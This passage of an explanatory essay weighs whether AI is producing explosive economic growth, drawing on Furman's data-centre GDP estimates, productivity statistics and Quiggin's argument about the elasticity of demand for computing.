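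AI investment is also booming. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the AI buildout will need about 3.6% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would make it larger relative to the economy than the railway, electrification or telecommunications booms. That would easily move the information technology test in the direction Nordhaus described. But Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Companies are partly replacing one kind of capital with another, which is different from total capital growing much faster than output.

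Furman used the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy to estimate what the data centres have done for growth. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on them was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. The building work has therefore raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the stock market boom that came with it. (The equipment does count as output in the countries that make it, so the effect on world output must be larger.)

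This spending would raise GDP in the short run even if the data centres turned out to be useless. Nordhaus's productivity test is whether the same amount of work produces more, and Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large". The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put output per hour in nonfarm businesses 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, but quarterly growth varies a lot.

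Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They think the recent improvement in productivity growth probably comes from causes older than the spread of generative AI. If output per hour keeps growing by 2.1% a year, it will be about 90% higher in 2057 than it is now. People would be much richer, but growth would not be explosive.

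### Quiggin's argument about demand

The Australian economist John Quiggin made a related argument in his 2005 review of *The Singularity Is Near*. Computing had improved enormously, he wrote, but outside that narrow sector technological change had "slowed to a crawl". His copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from the United States, about as long as a steamship would have taken to bring one to his great-grandfather. He republished the review in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) because he thought it already contained the analysis economists now need for AI.

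The economic part of the argument is about the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more computing people buy when its price falls. Moore's law can make computing a million times cheaper without making growth explode, because the effect on growth also depends on the share of spending that goes to computing. If the price halves and people buy twice as much, the elasticity is 1 and they spend the same as before. Computing then adds the same amount to growth every year, however cheap it gets.

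To see how much depends on this number, suppose the price of computing halves every two years and computing takes 2.5% of all spending in 2026. The calculation uses the elasticity of substitution between computing and everything else, which is almost the same as this number while computing's share of spending is small.

| Elasticity | Computing's share of spending in 2057 | What it adds to yearly growth by then |
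|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3% | 0.1 percentage points |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 1.25 | 27% | 9 percentage points |
| 1.5 | 85% | 29 percentage points |

If the elasticity is 1 or less, there is no economic singularity in 2057 or at any other time, but if it is 1.5, the economy would be doubling every two or three years in 2057. Quiggin's argument therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth, but it shows that predicting it from Moore's law requires an assumption about demand as well as about chips.

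Spending on data centres is rising as a share of GDP, which suggests that the elasticity is currently above 1. But companies are building for customers they expect, and the elasticity could fall once people have all the computing they want. AI might also raise the elasticity. Demand for spreadsheets is limited, but computing that can do the work of a lawyer or an engineer competes for the money now spent on wages, which make up most of companies' spending. The strength of Quiggin's argument therefore depends on how much human work AI can replace, and physical work is again the largest uncertainty.

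The usual reply to all the economic evidence is that output statistics lag behind what AI can do. Carollo and colleagues find that AI use is growing rapidly but that most firms use it little or not at all. Factories similarly took decades to reorganise around electric motors. In October 2025 the best agent could do only one in forty of the Remote Labor Index projects, so its successors have hardly had time to change national productivity. An intelligence explosion could also begin inside a single company long before it visibly affected GDP.

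Slow adoption is a good reply in 2026, but it gets weaker every year. Freelance projects need no clinical trials and very little reorganisation, because a client can send the work to an AI system instead. If AI can do nearly all of these projects by the end of 2027 and American productivity is still growing by about 2% a year in the mid-2030s, slow adoption will be a much less convincing explanation, and Quiggin's will look better.
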